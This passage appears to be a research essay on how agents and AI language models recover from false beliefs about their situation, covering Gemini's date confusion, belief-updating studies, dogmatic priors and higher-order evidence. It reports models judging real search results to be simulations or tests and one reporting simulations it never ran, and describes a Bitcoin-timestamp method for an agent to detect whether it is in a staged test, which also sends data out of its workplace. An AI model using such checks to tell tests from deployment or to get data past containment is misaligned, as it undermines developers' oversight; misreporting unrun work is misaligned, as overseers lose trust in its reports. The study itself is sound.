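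The rule keeps recovery possible, but it doesn't help when the likelihood ratio is near one, and an agent can't apply it to a hypothesis it has never thought of. Suppose an agent sees web pages dated 2025 and considers only two explanations: it is 2024 and the user is playing a joke, or it is 2024 and the computer's clock is wrong. If the pages have a probability of one in a million under the joke explanation and one in a billion under the faulty clock explanation, the likelihood ratio is 1,000 in favor of the joke. Starting from even odds, an agent that follows Bayes' rule correctly becomes 99.9% sure of the joke without ever considering that it might be 2025.

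The agent can guard against this by checking whether all its hypotheses predict the data badly. Both explanations made the web pages extremely unlikely, which suggests that a hypothesis is missing, but a low probability alone doesn't show this. If a coin is fair and the agent knows it, any particular sequence of twenty tosses still has a probability of about one in a million. The agent therefore needs to know how well a correct hypothesis would normally predict data of this kind. Even when the check reveals a problem, the agent still has to find the missing hypothesis.

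### The kidnapped robot

Roboticists have solved a version of this problem. A mobile robot has to work out where it is on a map from what its sensors detect. In Monte Carlo localisation, a common method, its program keeps a large set of guesses called particles, each of which is a possible position and heading:

1. If the robot knows nothing about where it is, the program scatters the particles over the whole map.
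2. When the robot moves, the program moves every particle in the same way, with a little random variation.
3. When a sensor reading comes in, the program gives each particle a weight according to how likely that reading would be from there.
4. The program draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights, so it copies good guesses and drops bad ones.

This method, called a particle filter, approximates Bayes' rule. After a few rounds, the particles usually gather around the robot's true position.

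Now suppose someone carries the robot to another room. Roboticists call this the kidnapped robot problem and use it to test whether a robot can recover from a catastrophic error about its location. It is harder than starting with no information, because the robot is confident and wrong. All its particles are still in the old room. The new readings fit them badly, but the program only compares the particles with one another, so it keeps copying the ones that fit least badly. Because there is no particle in the new room to copy, the true position in effect has a probability of zero, although nobody decided to rule it out. The same thing can happen even if nobody moves the robot, because a program with a limited number of particles sometimes drops all the ones near the true position by chance.

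Augmented Monte Carlo localisation fixes this by adding random guesses when the robot's predictions get worse. After each reading, the program works out the average weight of the particles, w_avg, and updates two running averages of it:

w_slow ← w_slow + α_slow (w_avg − w_slow)

w_fast ← w_fast + α_fast (w_avg − w_fast)

Because α_fast is much larger than α_slow, w_fast follows recent readings while w_slow reflects a longer period. When the program draws each new particle, it places it at random on the map with probability

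max(0, 1 − w_fast / w_slow).

If recent readings fit as well as usual, none of the new particles are random. If the long-run average fit (w_slow) is 0.8 and the recent average (w_fast) has fallen to 0.2, three quarters of them are random. Once a random particle lands near the true position, its weight is much higher than the others', and the program copies it until the whole set has moved there.

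The method deals with both difficulties in checking one's hypotheses. The robot uses its own past performance as the standard for how well a correct belief should predict, and the random guesses supply the missing hypothesis. Nobody has to tell the robot that it has moved.

But the robot can recover only if the map includes its true location, the sensors work, and the program can roughly predict the readings from each place. If two corridors look identical, no reading can tell them apart. If the robot stays lost for long enough, w_slow falls to the level of w_fast, and the program stops adding random guesses. A robot that has been wrong since it was switched on may never detect a decline, because it has no better period to compare with.

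The robot's mistake also gives it no reason to distrust its sensors. If its program assumed that most readings were false, a poor match between a wrong guess and the readings would hardly lower that guess's weight, and the alarm would not go off. An agent with a false belief about its situation may have this problem, because the belief itself can give it a reason to distrust what it sees.

### Chatbots that refused to believe the date

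The best-known example is Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 over the date in November 2025. According to his own post, which Mowshowitz quotes, he kept giving the model images and articles from 2025, and it insisted that they were fake. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and listed the "dead giveaways". When he gave it Google Image Search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery. He then realised that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

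A screenshot that Karpathy posted supports this account. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes the model attributing its mistake to out-of-date training data. BusinessGhana reported that the model also reassessed the articles it had rejected and confirmed headlines such as the delay of Grand Theft Auto VI. The model appears to have recovered, and its explanation of the mistake was correct.

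The likelihood ratio plausibly explains this. All the earlier evidence had come from Karpathy. If he was playing a trick, the model should have expected convincing forgeries, so each new article had a ratio close to one. He did not supply the results of the model's own search, and he could have faked them only by controlling the search engine. But Karpathy suspected he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), and switching on a tool may also change the text a model reads. Nobody reran the conversation to check whether the search results themselves made the difference.

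Access to search does not always correct a model's false belief about its situation. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes Gemini 3 answering questions in February 2026 with search switched on. Asked who led the US Department of War, it gave the right name, but in its reasoning it described the news reports it had found as signs of "alternate reality or satire". In another case, it decided that its search results were almost certainly simulated, and took the date in its prompt as further evidence that it was being tested. The user who got the 99% figure found that Gemini 3 would search to find out whether it was in a simulation, and often became more confident that it was.

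A staged setting would explain independent search results, which a trick by one user would not. If these models had started from that broader hypothesis, the results of the kind of search that corrected Karpathy's model would have had a likelihood ratio near one. The models still gave mostly reasonable answers because they treated the present as a hypothetical scenario and answered within it, so someone who read only the answers would have thought the error was gone.

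Earlier complaints on Google's developer forum show other ways a model can explain away evidence. In *Time craziness from the past* (2025), a user reports that Gemini 2.5 claimed to have checked a date website and found that it was May 2024, and that it called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), the model blamed dates in 2025 on a fault in the user's system clock. When the user questioned this, it withdrew the claim and apologised for a "complete error", but it kept the false belief, explaining that April 2025 was only about a year away. A user of Google's coding agent still ran into the same mistake in 2026, according to *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*.

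Missing information about recent events is only part of the cause. A model's training text ends before people start using the model, often by many months, so a model that accounted for this would expect the present to be later than anything it had read about. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests training models to expect this. A model trained this way would need no special explanation for web pages from 2025.

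The user who reported the 99% figure guessed that Gemini had done too much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on tests. Google DeepMind has evidence against this explanation for the date problem. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports "date confusion" in a version of Gemini that had been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses, but not yet any reinforcement learning. The same team's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and SFT.

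To find the source, the team fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts taken from Olmo, a different family of models. The resulting model still showed date confusion when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the team used Olmo's original responses. Using Gemini's responses only for the prompts that mentioned dates was enough to cause the confusion, and replacing those responses with Olmo's was enough to prevent it. But deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that the confusion fits the rest of Gemini's responses well enough to appear anyway. Developers may therefore have to train a model on examples of sensible reactions to unexpected dates, which corrects the belief from outside before any conversation begins.

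### How language models weigh evidence

Even when evidence clearly favours one side, a language model may not move as far as it should. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares the change in each model's log odds with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods. For an ideal agent the two changes would be equal, giving a slope of 1. The slopes the paper lists range from about 0.30 to 0.48. With a slope of 0.48, the five observations that should raise "real" from 1% to 71% would raise it only to about 12%, and the agent would need nine observations, not five, to pass even odds. Larger models were more consistent with Bayes' rule, but all the models tested had at most about 14 billion parameters and had not been trained as assistants. The low slopes may also partly reflect how improbable the test's evidence sentences were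 as text.

Other tests have found different errors. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models shown the results of biased coin flips broadly updated as they should, and that most of their error came from their initial beliefs. In poker, by contrast, *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) found that Llama-3.1-70B's updates were three to six times too large and barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). The model also gave bad hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%.

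The direction of the evidence can also matter. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested models on patients whose condition changed. Stronger evidence produced larger revisions, but signs of worsening moved the models more than equally strong signs of improvement. The difference was about 5 percentage points for subtle evidence and 20 for strong evidence.

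Models also differ in how much they respond to the same evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures this in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. After 16 short pieces of scientific evidence, Qwen3 without reasoning had moved 4.37 decibans towards the truth (multiplying the odds by about 2.7), and Claude Opus 5 had moved 1.39 (about 1.4). The smaller change is not necessarily worse, since a model may already have been close to the truth or may have rightly judged the evidence to be weak.

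How firmly a model holds a belief is harder to see than the belief itself. After two coin tosses, another toss should change an agent's prediction a good deal, but after forty it should hardly matter, even if the prediction was 50% both times. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this firmness in nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model either a written-out record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts, then added sixteen new tosses. The weight of the old belief, in tosses, is

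w = m × a / S,

where m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate still depends on the old evidence, and S is how strongly it depends on the new. For an ideal agent, w would be 64 in both cases. The models treated the record as worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary as worth between 9 and 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The difference can be large. Suppose half of the 64 old tosses were heads, but only four of the 16 new tosses are. The estimated chance of heads on the next toss should fall from 50% to 45%. If the old tosses count as only nine, it falls to 35%, and if they count as 151, it falls only to 48%. After its context is compacted, an agent could therefore give up a belief too easily or hold on to it too long. Because the error can go in either direction, no fixed correction would remove it.

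Evidence can have even less effect on a belief set by instruction. Li and colleagues told the models to assume a particular probability of heads, then asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. None of the models revised its answer in light of new tosses. This was partly obedience, because some of the instructions explicitly told the model to disregard observations. Still, a system prompt that describes an agent's situation could in practice act like a probability of one, which no evidence can change.

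Reasoning in writing removes much of the problem. When three of the models wrote down the old counts and added the new ones before answering, 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67, whether they were given as a summary or a record. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Two commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave both forms close to the correct weight, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55–73% of the weight of the record.

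*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar improvement in longer tasks. In one, a model had to identify a fictional protein by choosing experiments and updating its beliefs after each result. Without reasoning, models' final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal agent's. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout. A harder version required a numerical simulation. Models recognised this but sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it came close to the correct probabilities.

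Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events. When they asked in separate conversations, a model's answers contradicted one another more than 50% of the time in almost every test. When they asked within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A figure such as "99% simulated" may therefore describe one conversation rather than a lasting belief of the model.

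In the protein task, the researchers told the model how likely each result was for each kind of protein. An agent wondering whether its world is real has to estimate for itself how likely a simulation would be to contain a working search engine. If it thinks one is equally likely in a simulation and in the real world, it can do the arithmetic correctly and still be 99% confident that it is in a simulation.

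## Beliefs that keep the agent from meeting contrary evidence

In the calculations so far, the agent received evidence regardless of what it did. But an agent's beliefs influence its actions, which determine much of what it sees. An agent that is sure it saved a file has no reason to open the folder, so it never finds the folder empty. A belief is self-confirming if acting on it produces only observations that fit it. A false belief of this kind can last indefinitely, even if the agent reasons correctly from everything it sees.

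### Superstitions about untried actions

Levine and Fudenberg's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) gave the idea its standard form in game theory. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if the player did something else. A Nash equilibrium requires them to be right about that too.

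Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs of this kind "superstitions". In one of their examples, a policy maker chooses between high and low inflation. Low unemployment is worth 2 to the policy maker and low inflation is worth 1. Unemployment will be low either way, but the policy maker believes low inflation would raise it.

| Policy | Payoff the policy maker expects | Actual payoff |
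|---|---|---|
| High inflation | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Low inflation | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The policy maker chooses high inflation and sees low unemployment, just as expected. Nothing in this result reveals what low inflation would have done, so the policy maker goes on collecting 2 when 3 was available. (The paper gives the payoff from high inflation as 1, but its own figures add up to 2.)

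False beliefs that discourage an action can outlast false beliefs that encourage one, because acting on a false belief tends to expose it. A policy maker who wrongly thinks a bad policy is good would try it and see the damage. The same goes for an agent's beliefs about its own abilities. An agent that wrongly thinks it can write to a directory finds out when the write fails, but one that wrongly thinks it can't may never try. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been in this position when it cut work short because it believed it was running out of room, and so missed the chance to find out that there was room left.

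An agent could correct a false belief about an untried action by trying it, but a rational agent may not think it worth the risk. Fudenberg and Levine simulated an agent with a safe option worth 0 and a new one that yielded either +1 or −1. The new option was worth 0.2 on average, but the agent initially expected −0.2. If it valued each period's payoff at half the previous period's, it never tried the new option. If it valued each at 90% of the previous one's, it used the new option about half the time, with earlier periods weighted more heavily. But when the new option was worth 0.5 on average and the agent initially expected −0.5, even the more patient agent never tried it, although it had more to gain.

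A partial experiment can also mislead. In another of their examples, two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. If only one country stops granting them, the investors all move to the other, so it looks as if ending monopolies drives investment away. If both stopped at once, the investors would stay and each country's total welfare would rise from 3 to 4. An agent makes a similar mistake when it tries one website, finds it blocked by a firewall, and concludes that it has no internet connection.

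An agent that knows how its environment works can sometimes do without experiments. A policy maker who knew what consumers wanted could work out how they would respond to low inflation without trying it.

### An ideal agent that never explores

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that even a perfect reasoner may not explore enough to escape its false beliefs. They study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no real computer could run. AIXI gives a prior probability above zero to every environment in a very broad class, which includes all those a computer program could simulate. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

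Take any policy π, meaning a complete rule for how to behave, that a program could carry out. Leike and Hutter build a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow π:

1. They start with an ordinary prior ξ, which is a weighted mixture of all the environments.
2. They define an environment ν that behaves just as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, its reward drops to 0 and stays there.
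3. They combine the two into a new prior, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number.
4. While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same observations. The probability of ν therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε), whatever the agent sees.
5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from deviating, which is less than ε. As long as it would expect more than ε from following π, that is its only optimal choice.

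If ε is 0.1, for example, the agent is about 91% sure that deviating leads to disaster. It will stick to a policy it expects to earn 0.15, even if another policy would earn close to 1. Cromwell's rule doesn't help, because the agent already gives every environment in its class some probability. It stays stuck because each observation it makes has a likelihood ratio of exactly one.

The theorem also assumes that the possible actions and observations are finite in number, and that the agent discounts the future enough for its total reward to be finite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. According to Leike and Hutter, a dogmatic prior can also trap other Bayesian agents if the prior can be chosen freely. The trapped agent need not be wrong about anything it sees, since its estimate of its own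 policy's performance converges to the truth. In a game that rewards predicting the next digit of a binary sequence, it might keep a policy that is right a third of the time, although random guesses would be right half the time.

This trap depends on the agent's fear of lasting disaster. An agent that cares only about its next reward learns to predict such sequences, because the threat of later punishment can't deter it. A sufficiently far-sighted Bayesian agent also learns to act well if it considers only a certain class of environments in which no mistake is permanent.

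Leike and Hutter designed their prior to cause problems and regard it as unnatural, although they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They prove that such priors exist but don't show that real agents have them. An instruction could plausibly have a similar effect, though. If a system prompt warns an agent that examining its environment in any way will make the task fail, the agent has a reason never to check whether the warning is true.

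Forcing the agent to explore removes the trap but exposes the agent to danger. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. Its average performance approaches the best possible, whichever prior it started with, but it has to take some actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the disaster it fears is real, it finds out by suffering it. An agent that is unsure of its situation should therefore look for tests that are safe whichever hypothesis is true. This rules out attacking a server to see whether it is real, even if the result would be informative.

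### Evidence the agent sees but does not notice

Exploring more does not always correct a false belief. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, study an agent that can see what all its options would have yielded and can look up any past data it considers useful. It can still keep a harmful false belief, because it pays attention only to what its model of the world treats as relevant.

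Their main example is a patient who often takes a cold medicine. She is unsure how often she recovers quickly with the medicine, but thinks she knows that she rarely does without it. She therefore keeps track of her recovery only when she takes it. If quick recovery is worth b to her and the medicine costs c, she ends up taking it whenever

believed chance of quick recovery without it < true chance with it − c/b.

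Suppose half of her colds clear up quickly with or without the medicine, but she believes that only 20% do without it. She then thinks the medicine raises her chance of a quick recovery by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If c/b is 0.2, which is less than 0.3, she will keep buying a useless medicine. She would discover her mistake if she counted her quick recoveries without the medicine, but she sees no reason to count them.

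Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call an error attentionally stable if, in the long run, the data the agent notices do not become infinitely less likely under its false model than under the true one. They also prove that an agent that ignores everything it considers useless may never notice an event to which its model assigns zero probability, because it sees no use in checking for that event.

Whether an agent notices its error depends on what else it has to pay attention to. A man who believes in a miracle cure for baldness may be surprised that he is still buying the cure and not the shampoo he would need if his hair had grown back. Someone who believes in a miracle cure for colds gets no such surprise, because colds always end. Doubt also helps, because if she were less sure how quickly she recovers without the medicine, she would keep track of how long her colds last and learn the truth.

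The theory exaggerates how completely people can ignore what they don't expect, as its authors acknowledge. But they cite evidence that people do overlook useful data. In one study, Indonesian seaweed farmers paid no attention to pod size, although they had plenty of data to learn that it mattered. In another, the economist Steven Levitt found a bagel business's pricing mistake from the same data its owner had.

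An agent that is certain it is in a test has little reason to check whether an error message looks like one from a real server. Compaction may make this worse, because the agent's summary may leave out the details that would have exposed its mistake.

### Language models that stop learning from their questions

Researchers have found similar patterns in language models that must ask questions to gather information. These studies concern puzzles, diagnoses and users' tastes, so they are only indirect evidence about beliefs that models hold about themselves.

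Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, describe "belief traps". They measure how wrong an agent is by Ψ = −log *b*(*s*\*), where *b*(*s*\*) is the probability it gives to the true answer. Ψ is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth, and it grows as that probability shrinks. The agent is in a belief trap if, from then on, its expected error never falls:

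E[Ψ at the next step] ≥ Ψ now.

They prove that an agent can fall into such a trap if its updating errors grow at least in proportion to how wrong its beliefs already are. Tests of two Qwen models on one task fit this assumption. The trap also harms reinforcement learning. If a model asks good questions early on but then repeats unhelpful ones until it fails, training can penalise the good questions too.

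The remedy is to end a training run early once the agent stops making progress. In a game where the agent has to guess a hidden number, the software stops the run when a guess contradicts the feedback so far. With one training algorithm, this raised the success rate in that game from 61.26% to 91.36%. With another, success at recommending films rose from 14.67% to 55.67%. Some other gains were under one percentage point. Occasionally stopping runs at random also raised accuracy on a task about identifying electronic circuits, from 61.67% to 69%, so part of the benefit may come simply from shorter runs. The agent does not recover on its own. The training software detects that it is stuck, in two tasks by comparing the agent's estimate with the correct answer.

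A later paper from largely the same team, Zou, Chen and colleagues' *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026), examines how training can produce agents that neither seek evidence nor use it. The team studied models rewarded only at the end of a task. If a model can't use the answers it gets, asking good questions doesn't raise its reward, so it doesn't learn to ask them. A model that asks poor questions also gets little practice at using good answers, so the two weaknesses reinforce each other.

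To test how much a model relied on patients' answers, researchers had it diagnose simulated patients and replaced every answer with "Unknown". Before training, this reduced its score from 41.25 to 30.50. After training, the score fell only from 61.00 to 55.50. A measure of how consistently the model kept to its initial judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8. The trained model was better at diagnosis but less responsive to its patients. It may have learned to get more out of the initial description, which wouldn't necessarily be a fault, but a model that relies on its first impression will find it harder to recover when that impression is wrong.

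Zou and colleagues counter this by marking individual steps as informative or uninformative during training. The method beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons and raised the score on one task about users' preferences from 18.33 to 80.33. The score on that task was still 30.3 when they flipped the marks at random half the time, which left the marks with no information. The results may therefore vary considerably between runs, or part of the gain may have another cause. As with belief traps, the correction comes from the training process rather than the agent.

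### Giving an agent rules it can test

An agent may do better if the software around it makes it state its beliefs in a form that evidence can contradict. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. The language model's weights stay fixed, and a separate store holds rules of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will happen". The system proposes one or more rules when a result is surprising or when the agent lacks knowledge that matters for a decision. The agent can then run an experiment, and the system specifies in advance which results would count for or against a rule. If C did not hold, the test is inconclusive.

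A rule can guide the agent's actions only after it has passed independent tests in different episodes and with different objects. The event that suggested the rule is not enough to justify it. If counterexamples appear later, the rule is narrowed, suspended or retired.

In one simulated household, an agent had to cool a mug. Without learned rules, it tried to use the fridge from across the kitchen, got the response "Nothing happens", and never recovered within its 50-decision limit. With a rule learned from cooling bread and lettuce, it walked to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions. Across all such tasks, the full system raised the success rate from 42.54% to 66.42% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.78% to 76.12% with GPT-5.4.

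In a second test, more directly relevant to recovery, the agent had to learn which key opened a door, and after 20 episodes the researchers switched the key without telling it. In one version, EvoBelief succeeded in 78.33% of episodes before the switch and 81.67% after it. Without learned rules, the same agent succeeded in 1.67% and 0%. When the researchers removed the active experiments, the important rules never gained enough support, and the agent did no better than it had with its original beliefs.

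Nobody told the agent about the new key, so this is recovery, at least by the model and its software together. However, the system tests its rules about how an environment responds to actions, and it does not apply the same tests to its separate picture of the agent's current situation. The belief "this world is simulated" also predicts no particular result until someone says what a simulation would do differently. The experiments took place in text-based worlds where mistakes did no harm. Wang and colleagues suggest strict risk limits or human approval for experiments in the real world.

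### Testing whether the world is real

A good test of an agent's situation must have a result that would probably differ between the hypotheses, because that difference shifts the odds. If the agent suspects deception, the expected result must also be hard to fake. Loading a web page is a poor test of whether the internet is real, because a simulator can easily supply one. Agents sometimes attempt such checks. In one of the 2026 incidents, for example, a model tested whether its internet connection was real.

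The Rusty Claw's *Am I in a (cheap) simulation?* proposes a more demanding test. The Rusty Claw is a public message server for AI agents, and its test uses Bitcoin, whose transactions are stored in a public chain of blocks. To add a block, computers have to try enormous numbers of inputs to a function called SHA-256 until one gives a sufficiently small output. Finding such an input costs about 3 bitcoins' worth of computing per block, but checking it takes almost no work. The test goes as follows:

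1. Before reading anything about the current state of Bitcoin, the agent writes down from memory how difficult it was to produce a block near the end of its training data.
2. It writes a new message and uses a free service, OpenTimestamps, to record the message's SHA-256 output, or hash, in a new block.
3. It writes its own SHA-256 program and checks that the proof connects its message to the block, and that the block took a plausible amount of work to produce.
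4. It runs the same program on inputs whose correct results it already knows, including some that should fail.

The message has to be new because a simulator could copy an old block. The agent has to remember the difficulty because a simulator could pass off an easy block as genuine. The known cases guard against tampering with the program's results, since a simulator that follows a fixed rule can't distinguish the real check from them. A language model that makes up the computer's output can't compute SHA-256 without running code.

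The check could therefore expose a simulation made of stored web pages or improvised tool results. The Rusty Claw lists the public agent tests it found in use in October 2026 and classes them all as cheap simulations of this kind. AI companies' private tests may differ. As the proposal acknowledges, the check can't rule out an expensive simulation, in which a capable model follows the agent's code and falsifies only the results that matter.

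A developer could also defeat the timestamp check more easily, by connecting a staged test to the real internet or letting only the timestamp request through. The agent would then receive a genuine proof. Passing the check shows that a message reached the real Bitcoin network and a real proof came back, but not that the customer, company or server the agent is dealing with is real.

A failed request is even weaker evidence, because many real agents also work on closed networks, as Gemini 3 did when it argued about the date without a search tool. If the request succeeded in 60% of real deployments and 1% of simulations, a success would multiply the odds that the deployment is real by 60, while a failure would cut them only to about 40% of their previous value. If developers began letting the request through in 10% of simulations, a success would multiply the odds by only 6.

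The test also sends data outside the agent's workplace, which may be against the rules of its job. The Rusty Claw presents a way to send messages out of a simulation as a benefit, but a developer trying to contain a model would see it as a security failure. Someone may have to make the test a routine step, because a confident agent won't think to run it.

The simulator controls everything the agent reads, but the test assumes that the agent's memory and reasoning are sound. An agent that misremembers the difficulty, or makes the same error in its program and in its known cases, could get the wrong answer even if its world is real.

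## Can a mind that may be faulty check itself?

A test of whether the world is real works only if the agent that runs it can remember and reason properly. An agent with a false belief about its situation may not be able to, since faulty memory or reasoning may be what produced the belief. This suggests a general argument against unaided recovery:

1. To correct a false belief about its situation, an agent has to judge that its evidence counts against the belief.
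2. It makes this judgement with the same faculties, memories and assumptions that produced the belief.
3. A check that shares a fault with what it checks cannot be relied on to find that fault.
4. So an agent cannot be relied on to correct such a belief by its own means.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces a version of this idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. He thought that using reason to show that reason is reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest, a question to which an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

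If the argument works, it also applies to some kinds of outside help. An agent that hears the truth from someone else still has to judge whether to believe it, as Gemini 3 did when Karpathy told it what year it was. Only a correction that bypasses the agent's judgement, such as clearing its context or retraining it, avoids the problem.

### Tests that a faulty source would pass

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives an example of a useless self-check. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge but does not know whether it is reliable. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this on many days, she concludes that the gauge is always right.

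Vogel calls this bootstrapping. If the gauge were stuck at "full", Roxanne would still record a perfect match every day, because her only information about the tank comes from the gauge. A perfect record is certain whether or not the gauge works, so its likelihood ratio is one. An agent would make the same mistake if it checked its memory of saving a file against a log it had written from memory.

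Some self-checks do slightly better. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* sets out Stewart Cohen's version, in which a person tests their colour vision by looking at coloured cards. Each time a card looks red, they conclude that it is red and count this as a success. Cohen points out that they would notice if things kept changing colour. But if red things always looked green to them, the test might not reveal it.

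An agent may therefore detect an erratic fault in itself but miss a consistent one. If its memory garbled dates at random, it would remember conflicting dates and could tell that something was wrong. But a model whose training text ends in 2024 may get the same wrong year every time, and so have no conflict to notice.

Philosophers disagree about whether bootstrapping can produce knowledge. William Alston argued that nobody can show perception, memory or reasoning to be reliable without relying on it. He also held that a belief is justified if it comes from a sufficiently reliable source, even if the believer doesn't know that the source is reliable. On this view, Roxanne can learn by bootstrapping that her gauge is reliable, if it is. Vogel thinks this result is absurd and rejects the view. Alston conceded that a believer in crystal balls could defend them in the same way, so this kind of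 argument doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust.

Under a stricter rule, a source would give knowledge only to someone who already knows that it is reliable. But to learn that a source is reliable, one must first know that some of its reports are true. Together, these two requirements make knowledge impossible. Ancient sceptics raised this difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no fully satisfactory solution.

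An agent can correct a false belief without proving that all its faculties are reliable. It needs a check that would probably come out differently if the belief were false. Roxanne could check her fuel gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. Her eyesight might also be poor, but a stuck gauge would not make her misread the dipstick.

### Evidence that one's own judgement is impaired

Sometimes an agent learns that its judgement may be impaired, without learning which of its conclusions are wrong. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. *Lucky to be rational* (Elga, 2008) describes a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Elga argues that she should become much less confident in her calculation, even if she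 did it perfectly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version with numbers. The pilot knows that her instruments support either "enough fuel" or "not enough fuel" with a probability of 0.99. She also knows that pilots at this altitude correctly work out which one only half the time. If she goes by that success rate, her confidence that she has enough fuel should be

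0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

So an agent can stop relying on a belief without finding anything wrong with it. This partly answers the claim that the agent must first judge that its evidence counts against the belief. However, the pilot has only come to doubt her belief. To find out whether she has enough fuel, she has to redo the calculation at a lower altitude or ask someone on the ground.

The example also assumes, as Elga says in a footnote, that hypoxia does not affect how the pilot reasons about the news that she may be hypoxic. This may not hold for real pilots. A magazine article that Elga quotes warns that hypoxia can make pilots feel more confident and relaxed than usual, and advises them to plan for it. An impaired pilot needs to do less reasoning if she made a plan on the ground, because she only has to compare her altitude with a limit she chose earlier.

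Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, concludes that people with evidence that their reasoning is impaired must set that reasoning aside, at least to some extent, when judging whether it is impaired. In the paper's example, someone solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug. The drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, and they don't notice any impairment. The person might argue that they must be immune because their answer is correct. This could be true, but people affected by the drug would say the same thing just as confidently. Assuming that immune people nearly always solve the puzzle, the person should think that their answer has roughly a 20% chance of being right.

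An agent that doubts its own reasoning can still use facts about how it reasoned. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, distinguishes between relying on a piece of reasoning and relying on facts about it. Suppose someone adds up a few numbers, checks the answer several times with a pencil and a calculator, and gets 17. A friend who seems to have been just as careful announces 13. The person can reasonably stay confident, because people who check a simple sum that carefully are rarely wrong and the friend is probably joking. They could have reasoned this way before seeing the numbers, so the reasoning doesn't assume that 17 is correct.

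An agent can also use the feeling of having seen through a trick as evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often the feeling is right. In a multiple-choice test with decoy answers, someone who suddenly sees why a tempting answer is wrong has probably avoided a decoy. If the test has just as many correct answers designed to look like decoys, the same feeling is much weaker evidence. An agent that thinks it has seen through a staged environment should therefore ask how reliable such impressions have been.

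Some philosophers deny that higher-order evidence should affect the original belief. The pilot's altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and her instruments may still clearly support her answer. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio also raises a regress problem. If an agent has a rule for when to distrust its reasoning, it may have reason to doubt that rule too, and then need another rule to handle that doubt. The regress ends only if the agent follows some rule that no doubt can override.

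Self-doubt also has a drawback, because people who are immune to the drug lose confidence in correct answers. But a pilot who ignored the risk of hypoxia could make a worse mistake by bootstrapping, as Roxanne does. Sophie Horowitz points out that if the pilot kept her full confidence on flight after flight, she could count each conclusion as a success and decide that altitude never affects her.

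Distrusting all of one's reasoning would be self-defeating, because an agent would also have to distrust the reasoning that led it to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen and Katia Vavova therefore distinguish two requirements for revising beliefs. Requiring an agent to revise any belief that it has no independent reason to trust leads to general scepticism, which can be avoided by requiring revision only when the agent has good independent reason to think it is mistaken.

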